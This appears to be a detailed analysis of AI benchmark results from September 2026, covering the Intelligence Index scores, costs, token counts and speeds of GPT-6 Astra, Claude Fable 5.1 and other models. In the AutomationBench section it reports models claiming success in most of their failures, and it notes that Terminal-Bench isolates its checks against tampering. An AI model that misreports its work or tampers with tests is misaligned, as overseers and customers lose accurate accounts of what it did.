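It is only a correlation between different models, though, and predates Astra. Artificial Analysis found no strong link between total turns and performance. Gemini 3.5 Flash took about 88 turns per task, among the most of any model, and still ranked far below the leaders. The ratings suggest that Astra's reports are more often right than Sol's but may need more tidying before a customer sends them out.

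### GDP.pdf: reading professional documents

GDP.pdf comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests. It has 100 tasks in ten fields, including law, insurance, construction and healthcare. Each task is a question about a document such as a lease, a floor plan or a clinical guideline. The documents have 4,592 pages in total, and the answers have to meet 1,275 criteria. The model gets no tools and has to answer in a single turn.

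The questions come from professionals' own work. In *GDP.pdf*, Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a major error on it, such as a wrong answer or an invented claim. This selection partly explains the low scores. The paper acknowledges that they measure performance on deliberately difficult questions, not on document work in general.

Many errors come from small details that change the answer. One task is to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes Mastercard's date and takes it out of the top five, but most models ignored the footnote. Another task is to explain how to drill holes in a titanium alloy pipe. Every model recommended brad-point bits, which is reasonable general advice, but the document advises against them for this job. Garre and colleagues found that a document's length didn't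 predict difficulty well, and several of the hardest tasks are one-line questions about a single table or figure.

### Why meeting most criteria is not enough

The main score is the all-pass rate, which gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. A judge gives each criterion a mark g of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. For a task with K criteria, the result is

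pass = g₁ × g₂ × … × g_K

The scores for each criterion are multiplied together, so a response that fails one criterion scores 0 on the whole task. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives the example of a question about which forms of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, an inherited disorder, are associated with a particular gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria (90.9%) but failed the task because it listed a related condition as a separate form of the disorder.

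With 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, the average task has about 13. If a model has the same chance p of meeting each criterion, and the criteria are independent of each other, its chance of meeting all 13 is p¹³:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of passing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 88% |

A model that meets 90% of the criteria would thus fail 75% of tasks. In practice, errors cluster, because one misread table can spoil several parts of the same answer. This leaves more of the other answers free of errors, so a real model can pass 25% of tasks while meeting fewer than 90% of the criteria overall.

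The rule is harsh but has a practical purpose. Someone who relies on a summary of an insurance policy without checking it needs the whole summary to be right, because a missed exclusion can reverse the conclusion.

### The GDP.pdf results

Astra had the highest score on 4 September, passing 33.2% of attempts. Sol passed 28.2% and Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%. Under the simple model above, these scores correspond to meeting about 92%, 91% and 90% of the criteria, so the all-pass rule turns small differences in accuracy into much larger differences in score.

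Each model makes 500 attempts, five per task. Chance can still move a score by about two percentage points between full runs, so Sol's lead over Fable 5.1 may be due to chance. Astra's seven-point lead over Fable 5.1 is harder to attribute to chance, though 100 documents are a small sample of professional paperwork. At GDP.pdf's 10% weight, that lead was worth 0.7 index points. Fable 5.1 would have needed a lead of about 93 Elo points on AA-Briefcase to offset it.

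In its article of 9 September, Artificial Analysis gave lower figures of 31% for Astra and 27% for Sol. By then, version 4.3 had started shrinking page images in more cases to fit developers' size limits. Small print and plan symbols are harder to read in a smaller image, which may have lowered both scores slightly. But the drops are also small enough to be chance, and they change the index by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

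Surge AI's own scores are not comparable with these. In July, it scored Sol at 30.7% and Fable 5 at 29.8%. It sends the original file through each developer's own document feature and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Artificial Analysis extracts the text and prepares the page images itself, so that differences between those document features don't affect the comparison. Its judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which receives the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document or the name of the model being tested.

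GDP.pdf is an odd choice for an update intended to make the index harder to game, because Surge AI has published all 100 tasks and their marking criteria, so a developer could train a model on them. There is little sign in the scores that this has happened. A model that had memorised the criteria should pass far more than a third of the tasks, but the highest score on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 33.4%, even after Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November.

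### Where the four-point gain came from

Astra's lead over Sol had been only 0.3 points under version 4.1.1. The published results for individual tests account for most of the new lead of about 4 points, with Elo differences converted to the 0 to 100 scale:

| Evaluation | Difference between Astra and Sol | Weight | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | +41 | 5% | +2.05 |
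| AA-Briefcase | +4.25 | 15% | +0.64 |
| GDP.pdf | +5.0 | 10% | +0.50 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | +4 | 10% | +0.40 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | −2.25 | 10% | −0.23 |
| **Total** | | | **+3.36** |

The lower hallucination rate accounted for about half of the lead, nearly twice as much as the two new tests combined. Under version 4.1.1, Astra had lost about 1.2 points on the tests missing from this table, which cancelled most of that benefit. Under version 4.2, Astra must have gained roughly 0.6 points on the same tests, excluding GPQA Diamond.

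One likely reason is that the weight of τ³-Banking, the customer-service test, fell from 14% to 5%. If Astra did poorly on it, the result would have lowered its score much less. The regrading of SciCode and AA-LCR may also have contributed. The new sampling for GDPval-AA v2 may have too, if Astra's rating on launch day was lower than the rating that produced the 45-point deficit reported on 9 September.

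Astra's lead over Sol grew by about 3.7 points from one version to the next, and the new tests accounted for only 1.1 of those points. Most of the rest came from changes to the weights and grading of existing tests.

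## 7 September: version 4.3 and the tie at 53

Three days after introducing version 4.2, Artificial Analysis replaced it with version 4.3. Claude Fable 5.1's two-point lead disappeared, and GPT-6 Astra shared first place:

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index, version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback) | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | Anthropic | 51 |
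| Claude Fable 5 (with fallback) | Anthropic | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Meta | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | OpenAI | 47 |

The best open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, were nine points behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis scored both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 44.

Version 4.3 brought forward two more changes from the planned version 5. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 at a weight of 10%, and AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking, the customer-service test, at 5%. All other weights stayed the same, and the only other change was the new handling of page images in GDP.pdf, the test on professional documents.

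### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can do technical jobs by typing commands. The jobs come from software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Test programs check the result, and an attempt counts only if it passes every check. In version 4.0 these checks run in a separate environment, so a model can't pass by tampering with them.

The new edition has harder tasks, but Artificial Analysis also changed the harness and the limits:

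| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 89 | 66 |
| Runs per task | 3 | 3 |
| Harness | Terminus 2 | mini-SWE-agent |
| Limit on length | 250 rounds of planning and commands | 500 steps |
| Time limit | Two hours, or more if the task allows it | Set by each task |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% or less | 59.1% |

The company's articles do not include Astra's exact score at max effort on the old edition, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for that edition, Fable 5.1 is first at max effort and second at xhigh, and Astra is third at high effort with 89.9%. Astra therefore scored no more than 89.9% at max effort.

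Fable 5.1 was ahead on the old edition and Astra on the new one. The obvious explanation is that the new tasks are harder, since two models that both solve about 90% of a test have little room to differ. The change of harness may also have played a part, because mini-SWE-agent shows a model the full, unsummarised record of its work at every step, which may suit some models better than others. The time limits could also favour a model like Astra that writes less to finish a job. Artificial Analysis changed all of this at once, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

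On the new edition, Opus 5 scored 49.0% and Sol 39.9%. With 66 tasks and three runs, each model makes 198 attempts, so the scores correspond to these numbers of successes:

| Model | Score | Successful attempts out of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 117 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.0% | 103 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49.0% | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9% | 79 |

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 14 attempts, or seven percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% margin on the difference between two such scores would be about ten points. This is only a rough guide, because the three runs of each task are not independent, but it suggests that Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 could be partly luck. Its 19-point lead over Sol is much too large to explain that way.

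OpenAI's launch figures for the same test rank the models in the same order, but Astra leads Fable 5.1 by only about two points. It is unusual for an independent tester to give a new model a more favorable result than its developer does. The test has a weight of 10%, so the difference between the two reported leads is worth half an index point, which is a lot when the totals are tied.

### AutomationBench-AA

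Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, developed AutomationBench from patterns in its customers' workflows. Artificial Analysis had been running its own version, AutomationBench-AA, since July. It uses 657 tasks that Zapier keeps private, in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The model works in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and must work out for itself which commands each application accepts. It gets one run per task, with at most 50 turns per run.

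AutomationBench-AA replaced a narrower test, τ³-Banking, which had 97 tasks, all for one bank. The model had to find the right rules among about 700 policy documents. Another language model played the customer, which added random variation. AutomationBench-AA has no simulated customer or judge. After the model stops, a program checks the data in the applications and does not use the model's account of its work.

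This matters because models often report success when they have failed. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one analysis of earlier models in which Claude Opus did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

In one of Zapier's example tasks, the agent must mark a deal with a customer, Meridian Corp, as won and notify the right team. The customer database has three companies with similar names. The spreadsheets with the exchange rate and the customer's status have outdated rows. The rules on whom to notify are in an email that the request doesn't mention, and they require an extra message if the customer has an urgent support case open. That case is filed under the parent company.

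Zapier checks six things at the end. Artificial Analysis divides such checks into two kinds:

- **Objectives** are things the agent has to bring about. Here it must mark the right deal as won, email the executive team with the correct details, and email the team that handles urgent support cases.
- **Guardrails** are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. Here it must not send the notice to any of three wrong teams.

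If the agent breaks no guardrail, its score for the task is the share of objectives it completed. If it breaks even one, it scores zero. Zapier's official metric is stricter and gives credit only when every check passes. The two rules would score the example as follows:

| What the agent does | Artificial Analysis | Zapier |
|---|---|---|
| Completes all three objectives and emails no wrong team | 100% | Pass |
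| Forgets the email about the urgent support case | 67% | Fail |
| Completes all three objectives but also emails a wrong team | 0% | Fail |
| Does nothing | 0% | Fail |

Separating objectives from guardrails keeps partial credit from rewarding inaction. An agent that did nothing would pass three of the six checks, because it would not have emailed a wrong team. Giving a zero for a broken guardrail also keeps an agent from earning credit by emailing everyone in the company to reach the right person. This rule lowers scores considerably. In July, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives but scored only 48.6%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026).

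### Partial credit and full completion

Astra scored highest, at 68.5%, followed by SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 at 66.7% and GLM-5.3 at 62.2%. Sol scored about 60%. Artificial Analysis also reported that Astra completed 41.6% of workflows in full without breaking a guardrail, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Opus 5.

The rates for Astra and Fable 5.1 are within one percentage point of OpenAI's launch figures, and Zapier's leaderboard lists Fable 5.1 at 31.4%. Zapier says scores typically vary by no more than 1% between runs, so these results look reliable.

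The choice of measure matters most for Sol. In OpenAI's launch figures, Sol trails Astra by 23 points on full completion. With partial credit, it trails by only about 8.5 points. Sol apparently does most of the work on many tasks but seldom finishes everything. If Artificial Analysis had used full completion in the index, Astra's lead over Sol on this test would have been worth about 1.2 index points instead of 0.4. A business that wants to leave a workflow unattended would care more about full completion, because someone still has to find and fix what the model leaves undone.

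Artificial Analysis' two September articles do not give Fable 5.1's score with partial credit, which is the score used in the index. It must be at least 32.1%, because every completed workflow earns full credit, and it can't be higher than Astra's leading 68.5%. If Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 were second and third, as the company's wording suggests, Fable 5.1 scored no more than 62.2%. It probably scored at least 48.6%, as Fable 5 did in July. A score between 49% and 62% would put it 6 to 20 percentage points behind Astra, which is worth 0.3 to 1.0 index points.

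Fable 5.1's result also depends more on its substitute here than it does across the index as a whole. When Zapier ran the test, Anthropic's safety filter blocked steps in 260 of the 657 tasks, and Opus 5 completed those steps before Fable 5.1 continued. Zapier counts these tasks towards the 31.4% but leaves the result out of its rankings by business area because it is not directly comparable.

Artificial Analysis did not publish a fallback rate for its own run. If the rate was similar and Artificial Analysis had scored the fallback tasks as failures, Fable 5.1 would have lost about two-fifths of its score on the test. That would have lowered its index score by about one point, enough to break the tie in Astra's favour.

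### How the two-point gap closed

The two new tests make up 15% of the index. To close a gap of exactly two points, Astra had to gain an average of about 13 percentage points on Fable 5.1 across those tests.

Terminal-Bench accounts for part of this. Fable 5.1 had led by at least 1.5 percentage points on the old edition, worth 0.15 index points. On the new edition, Astra led by 7.1 percentage points, worth 0.71 index points. Switching editions therefore moved Astra up by at least 0.86 index points relative to Fable 5.1.

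The remaining 1.1 points or so would require Astra's score relative to Fable 5.1's to have improved by about 23 percentage points when AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking. For example, Astra could have trailed by 9 points on the old test and led by 14 on the new one. That is plausible because Astra's results under the two earlier versions already suggested that it did poorly on τ³-Banking.

The harder Terminal-Bench took about 3.9 points off Fable 5.1's index score and about 3.1 off Astra's, assuming that Astra had scored close to 89.9% on the old edition. Yet Astra's index score fell by only about two points overall, from 55 to 53, so AutomationBench-AA must have made up most of the difference.

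The original gap may also have been less than two points before rounding. For example, scores of 56.6 and 55.4 would round to 57 and 55 but differ by only 1.2 points. In that case, the new Terminal-Bench would have closed most of the gap by itself. Astra's slightly lower GDP.pdf score counted against it, though Fable 5.1's score may have fallen too.

### Where the six-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from

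Astra had tied Sol on 3 September and led it by four points a day later. Under version 4.3, it led by six. Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the differences between the two models on seven of the eleven components. Multiplying each difference by the component's weight shows how much it adds to the lead. The two Elo ratings need converting first, and Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* page confirms that the usual conversion formula already applied to both in version 4.3.

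| Evaluation | Weight in version 4.3 | Astra compared with Sol | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | +4.5 (about 90 Elo) | +0.68 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | −2.25 (about −45 Elo) | −0.23 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | +8.5 | +0.43 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +19.2 | +1.92 |
| SciCode | 10% | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | +4 | +0.40 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | +41 | +2.05 |
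| GDP.pdf | 10% | +4 | +0.40 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | – | – |
| CritPt | 10% | – | – |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **+5.65** |

The sum may be slightly off because the index uses a frozen AA-Briefcase rating. Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that an average of the published scores can differ from the official index for this reason. The effect should be small here, because an error of ten Elo points on AA-Briefcase changes the index by less than 0.1 points.

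About four of the six points come from two components with a combined weight of 15%. Astra gives far fewer wrong answers when it doesn't know something, and it is much better at technical tasks on the command line. Without the drop in its hallucination rate, Astra would have scored about 51, tying with Opus 5 instead of Fable 5.1.

The four tests without published differences are SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) and CritPt (research physics). Together they carry 35% of the weight. If the lead was exactly six points, these tests contributed about 0.35 points of it, so Astra scored on average only about one percentage point higher than Sol on them. Because both totals are rounded, Astra's true average could be anywhere from two points lower than Sol's to four points higher. Astra could also have gained a lot on one test and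 lost ground on another.

This is a modest result for a model that OpenAI presented as a major advance in science and mathematics. On Terminal-Bench Science, one of the tests in OpenAI's launch charts, Astra scored nearly three times as high as Sol. That test lets a model run programs, look at the results and try again, whereas Astra had to answer Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt without tools when Artificial Analysis ran them in September. Astra may have improved on Sol mainly at long technical work, and much less at answering hard questions directly.

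### Different strengths behind the same score

Fewer scores are available for a comparison with Fable 5.1. Astra was ahead on at least four components:

| Evaluation | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Weight | Astra's advantage in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 49% | 27.4% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.1% | 52.0% | 10% | 0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | 31% to 33.2% | 26.2% | 10% | 0.5 to 0.7 |
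| AutomationBench-AA | 68.5% | Probably 49% to 62% | 5% | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **30%** | **2.6 to 3.5** |

Fable 5.1's score on GDP.pdf is from version 4.2, before Artificial Analysis changed how it handles page images. The table gives Astra's scores from both versions.

To tie with Astra, Fable 5.1 had to make up about three points on the remaining 70% of the index, which required an average lead of four or five percentage points. Artificial Analysis confirmed that Fable 5.1 scored higher on AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, and on SciCode. It also led on GDPval-AA v2, where it had the highest rating on 1 September and Astra was rated below Sol. It probably led on factual accuracy and Humanity's Last Exam as well.

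AA-Briefcase has the largest weight, so it alone can account for a good part of the three points. A lead of 100 Elo points on it adds 0.75 index points, slightly more than Astra's whole advantage on Terminal-Bench 4.0 does.

The two models both scored 53, but had different strengths. Fable 5.1 was better for reports, spreadsheets and scientific code, while Astra was better for command-line work, automated workflows and questions about dense documents. Astra was also less likely to make up an answer. For any one of these uses, the relevant benchmark score is a better guide than the index.

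### What a tie at 53 means

Artificial Analysis has not published decimals for version 4.3, but its announcement contains a clue about which model was ahead.

Fable 5.1 at both xhigh and max effort probably scored a fraction of a point higher than Astra at max effort. Artificial Analysis's chart of index scores against cost per task places both Fable 5.1 levels, each with a score of 53, on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model was both better and cheaper. Astra at max effort was cheaper than both, and cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5.1 at max. If Astra's exact score had also been higher, neither Fable 5.1 level would have been on the frontier. This inference assumes that the company used unrounded scores to draw the frontier.

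Artificial Analysis later published a comparison page, under version 4.3.2, that fits this reading. It lists Fable 5.1 at max first, Fable 5.1 at xhigh second and Astra at max third, all with 53. The page sorts models from highest score to lowest, so the order could reflect the hidden decimals. But the order is weak evidence, because sorting tied models by name would also put Claude before GPT.

Even if Fable 5.1 was ahead, the difference is too small to be meaningful. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index, based on more than ten runs of every evaluation on certain models. If that means one index point either way for each model, the margin on the difference between two models is about 1.4 points (the square root of 1² + 1²). Repeating all the tests could easily put Astra first. We can't even be confident that Opus 5, two points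 behind, is worse than the leaders, because the real gap before rounding could be little more than one point.

Repeated tests also use the same tasks. Each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is worth about 0.15 index points, so changing a few tasks could decide which model ranks higher. If the developers had picked 66 other tasks of the same kind, a model's score could plausibly have moved by up to 12 percentage points, or 1.2 index points. The difference between two models would usually move less, because a harder set of tasks lowers both scores.

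The weights are also a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and non-hallucination 5%. If it gave them 7.5% each, Astra would gain at least half a point on Fable 5.1, provided that Fable 5.1 is the more accurate of the two. That could be enough to put Astra in first place.

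## Cost, token use and speed in the results of 9 September

GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the Intelligence Index at an average cost of $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis, with both models at max effort. Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. The company opened its article of 9 September with the cost difference, rounding Astra's cost from 43% of Fable 5.1's to about 40%.

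### How Artificial Analysis averages cost and tokens

For each evaluation, Artificial Analysis adds up what the model's tokens cost, usually at the developer's own prices, and divides the sum by the number of tasks. It then weights the results in the same way as the scores, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains:

cost per task = w₁ × C₁/n₁ + w₂ × C₂/n₂ + …

Here w is an evaluation's weight in the index, C is the cost of running it, and n is its number of tasks. Output tokens per task is calculated the same way, with tokens in place of dollars. Output tokens include the model's reasoning, its answers and its instructions to tools.

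The weighting makes a large difference to the average cost because the tests vary so much in size. AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, had 6,000 short questions, while AA-Briefcase has 91 long office tasks, yet each carries 15% of the index. If a question cost 2 cents and an office task cost $10, a plain average over all 6,091 tasks would be 17 cents, but an average that gave the two tests equal weight would be $5.01.

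When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the per-task measures in June, it described them as plain totals divided by the number of tasks. The September figures don't fit that description. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists a cost of $5,324 for a full run of the index with Astra at max effort. Dividing this by the reported cost of $3.26 per task gives about 1,600 tasks, far fewer than the questions in AA-Omniscience alone. A plain average would have been less than 60 cents per task.

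The $3.26 figure therefore mostly reflects long jobs. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured about 139,000 output tokens per AA-Briefcase task for Claude Fable 5. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a task of that length adds about 21,000 tokens to the average. With either model, a customer who mainly asks short questions will pay much less per question than the index figure.

The figure is also an estimate, not the exact amount Artificial Analysis paid. The company says it combines the token counts that developers report with its own regular measurements of how much input a model typically reads from the cache. This makes the estimate more useful to customers, whose share of cached input may differ from that of a single test run.

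### Output tokens and everything else

Both developers charge $50 per million output tokens, so each model's output cost is easy to calculate. The rest of the cost is for input and the cache.

| Cost per task at max effort | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | $1.35 (27,000 tokens) | $3.90 (78,000 tokens) | $2.55 |
| Input and cache | $1.91 | $3.73 | $1.82 |
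| **Total** | **$3.26** | **$7.63** | **$4.37** |

Output accounts for 58% of the cost gap. The split for Fable 5.1 is slightly inaccurate because Claude Opus models answer some requests in its place, and Opus 5 costs half as much per token. If Opus 5 wrote 4% of the output tokens, the output would cost $3.82 instead of $3.90.

Fable 5.1 costs more to run than Astra because it uses more tokens. Its list prices are no higher than Astra's, and its cache reads cost a quarter as much.

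This is true of input as well as output. Because a model rereads the record at each turn, the amount it reads grows much faster than the number of turns. If every turn adds one page to the record, a model that takes n turns reads 1 + 2 + … + n pages, or n(n + 1)/2. On GDPval-AA v2, the test of office documents, Astra took 24 turns per task and Fable 5.1 took 60. By this formula, Astra would read 300 pages and Fable 5.1 would read 1,830, about six times as many. At a quarter of the price per page, Fable 5.1's reading would still cost about 1.5 times as much as Astra's. This is in line with the table, where Fable 5.1's input and cache cost almost twice as much as Astra's.

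Artificial Analysis reported on 1 September that Anthropic's cut in the cache price, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, lowered the cost of Fable 5.1 by about $1.40 per task on version 4.1.1 of the index. The model must therefore have read nearly 1.9 million tokens from the cache per task. Even with that saving, it cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

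If Fable 5.1 read at least as much under version 4.3, it would have cost more than $9 per task at the old cache price. At Anthropic's cache price, Astra's cost would fall to $1.83 if all $1.91 of its input and cache cost came from cache reads, and by less if some came from new input. OpenAI's surcharge on very long requests could raise Astra's cost above $3.26, and Artificial Analysis's definition of cost per task does not mention such surcharges.

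Other models show even more clearly that list price is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Opus 5's price per token is half of Astra's, but it costs $5.86 per task at max effort. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, has a fifth of Astra's price per token and costs $5.09 per task. It generates 118,000 output tokens per task and scores only 38.

Astra compares less favourably with OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Its prices are 2.5 times as high, but it costs only about 60% more per task at max effort, so it must use about 36% fewer tokens. On 3 September the higher cost looked like a poor trade, because the two models had the same score on version 4.1.1. Under version 4.3, Astra scores six points higher than Sol.

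### A Claude token holds less text

Comparing 27,000 tokens with 78,000 exaggerates how much more text Fable 5.1 produces than Astra. Each developer uses its own tokenizer to split text into tokens, and one tokenizer may split a phrase into four tokens where another splits it into three. Artificial Analysis takes its token counts from the developers, so Astra's output is counted in OpenAI's tokens and Fable 5.1's in Anthropic's.

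The company's speed figures allow an estimate of the difference. Until November, it measured every model's speed in OpenAI tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. It also published a time per task, which is the number of output tokens divided by the speed, so multiplying the time by the speed should give the output length in OpenAI tokens. The figures for Astra and Sonnet 5 are from 24 September, and those for the other two models are from 22 September, in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*.

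| Model, at max effort | Time per task | Speed (OpenAI tokens per second) | Time × speed | Reported output tokens | Reported ÷ calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 525 s | 52 | 27,300 | 27,000 | 1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 751 s | 66 | 49,600 | 78,000 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 804 s | 55 | 44,200 | 73,000 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 862 s | 79 | 68,100 | 118,000 | 1.7 |

For Astra, the calculation matches the reported number. For Fable 5.1, the reported number is about 1.6 times the calculated one at all five effort levels. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's tokenizer produces about 1.6 times as many tokens as OpenAI's for the same text. In that case, Fable 5.1 uses 2.9 times as many tokens as Astra but writes only about 1.8 times as much text.

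The two models have the same price per token, but the same amount of text costs about 60% more with Fable 5.1 because its tokens are smaller. Its output would cost $2.48 instead of $3.90 if the text were counted as 49,600 OpenAI tokens at $50 per million. So of the $2.55 difference in output costs between the models, about $1.40 comes from the smaller tokens and $1.10 from the longer output. The split will vary with the material, because tokenizers differ in how they handle code, tables and different languages.

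Cost per task avoids this problem because a dollar is the same for both models, so it is the better measure for anyone choosing between them.

### Effort levels and the Pareto frontier

Max effort is the most expensive setting for either model. Astra's default is medium, so customers who don't change it get a model that scores 50 and costs $1.54 per task. The table lists both models at all five effort levels. The speeds and waits come from Artificial Analysis's comparison page, published under version 4.3.2, as it stood on 20 October. The output token counts come from the September pages.

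| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task | Output speed, 20 October (tokens per second) | Time to first token, 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, low | 46 | $0.82 | 4,000 | 56 | 2.3 s |
| Astra, medium | 50 | $1.54 | 10,000 | 58 | 4.7 s |
| Astra, high | 51 | $1.73 | 12,000 | 59 | 50 s |
| Astra, xhigh | 52 | $2.31 | 17,000 | 61 | 130 s |
| Astra, max | 53 | $3.26 | 27,000 | 66 | 265 s |
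| Fable 5.1, low | 47 | $2.37 | 22,000 | 57 | 2.0 s |
| Fable 5.1, medium | 49 | $2.98 | 28,000 | 56 | 2.9 s |
| Fable 5.1, high | 51 | $3.91 | 38,000 | 58 | 17 s |
| Fable 5.1, xhigh | 53 | $5.98 | 61,000 | 64 | 67 s |
| Fable 5.1, max | 53 | $7.63 | 78,000 | 69 | 174 s |

Both models gain less and less from additional spending. Astra gains four points for 72 cents from low to medium effort, but only one point for 95 cents from xhigh to max. For Fable 5.1, the last step costs $1.65 and leaves the rounded score unchanged. Astra's one-point gain is uncertain because Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* listed its xhigh score as 53 on 9 September, before version 4.3.2 recalculated the Elo ratings.

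Every Astra effort level from low to max is on the Pareto frontier for score and cost. Fable 5.1 is not on it at medium or high effort. At medium effort, Astra scores one point higher than Fable 5.1 for about half the cost. At high effort, the two models have the same score, but Astra costs 44% as much, which is enough to keep Fable 5.1 off the frontier.

According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's models made up most of the frontier for version 4.3. The others were two cheap models, MiMo-V2.5-Pro with a score of 26 and GLM-5.3-Flash with 42, and Fable 5.1 at xhigh and max. The two Fable 5.1 settings were presumably included because of unpublished decimals in their scores. Meta also had a place on the frontier under version 4.2, three days earlier.

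Some readers objected that the charts favor Astra by including it at many effort levels while most rivals appear only at their highest. The objection has some merit. A model with five entries can fill more of the frontier than a model with one, so counting entries is a poor way to judge a developer. The charts also don't show whether a rival included only at max effort would beat Astra at a cheaper setting.

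But adding more Astra entries can't put any of them on the frontier, because each must still be unbeaten on score and cost. A fair comparison includes every level of the rival models too, and Artificial Analysis has published those figures for three Claude models. No level of Fable 5.1 has a higher rounded score than Astra at the same or lower cost. Opus 5's five settings range from 39 points at $1.10 to 51 points at $5.86, and for each of them there is an Astra level that scores higher and costs less. Sonnet 5 is weaker still. Its low setting is cheaper than any Astra level, at $0.51, but it scores 24, while GLM-5.3-Flash scores 42 for $0.25.

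The objection fails for these models, though it could still hold for rivals from other developers that appear at only one level. It also doesn't affect the main comparison, because Astra would still match Fable 5.1's score at 43% of the cost if the chart showed only the max settings.

Astra's price increase over Sol also looks better when the lower effort levels are included. Sol at max effort scores 47 and costs about $2.04 per task, a figure inferred from the statement that Astra costs 60% more. Astra at medium effort scores three points higher and costs about a quarter less.

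Artificial Analysis draws a similar frontier for score and output tokens. On 1 September, for every model that scored above Sol at medium effort, some Fable 5.1 setting scored at least as high with no more tokens. Within days Astra replaced Fable 5.1 at the upper end of the frontier, and by 9 September all Astra's levels from low to max were on it. This chart is less reliable than the one for cost because the models use different tokenizers, but correcting for that would not change the order here. Even with its count divided by 1.6, Fable 5.1 at low effort uses about 14,000 tokens, which is more than Astra uses at high effort to score four points higher.

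### Speed and waiting time

Artificial Analysis had no speed figure for Astra on launch day. When it began publishing speed figures, it defined output speed as the number of tokens per second that arrive after the first token. Time to first token is the wait before that token arrives. Both figures measure OpenAI's and Anthropic's own services, so they depend on the companies' computers and how busy they are, as well as on the models.

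The company tested each service every three hours and took the median of the past 72 hours, using prompts of about 10,000 tokens. The published speeds therefore kept changing:

| Date | Astra, max: speed | Astra, max: wait | Fable 5.1, max: speed | Fable 5.1, max: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | None published | – | – | – |
| 9 September | 54 | – | – | – |
| 22 September | – | – | 66 | 312 s |
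| 24 September | 52 | 352 s | – | – |
| 16 October | 54 | – | – | – |
| 20 October | 66 | 265 s | 69 | 174 s |

In late September, Fable 5.1 generated text about a quarter faster than Astra, but by 20 October the two were nearly level. Most of that change came after 16 October, when Artificial Analysis still listed Astra at 54 tokens per second. Wait times also vary. In another copy of the October comparison, Artificial Analysis listed the same speeds at max effort but a wait of 191 seconds for Fable 5.1. Speeds can change within days, so a small difference on any one day is no reason to prefer either model.

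The waits of several minutes occur because neither model starts to send its answer until it has finished reasoning. A 500-token answer then takes less than ten seconds at October's speeds. At low or medium effort, both models started to answer within five seconds on 20 October. At high effort they had the same score, but Fable 5.1 started after 17 seconds and Astra after 50. The shorter wait might justify Fable 5.1's higher price for someone waiting at a screen, but it would hardly matter for a job that runs overnight.

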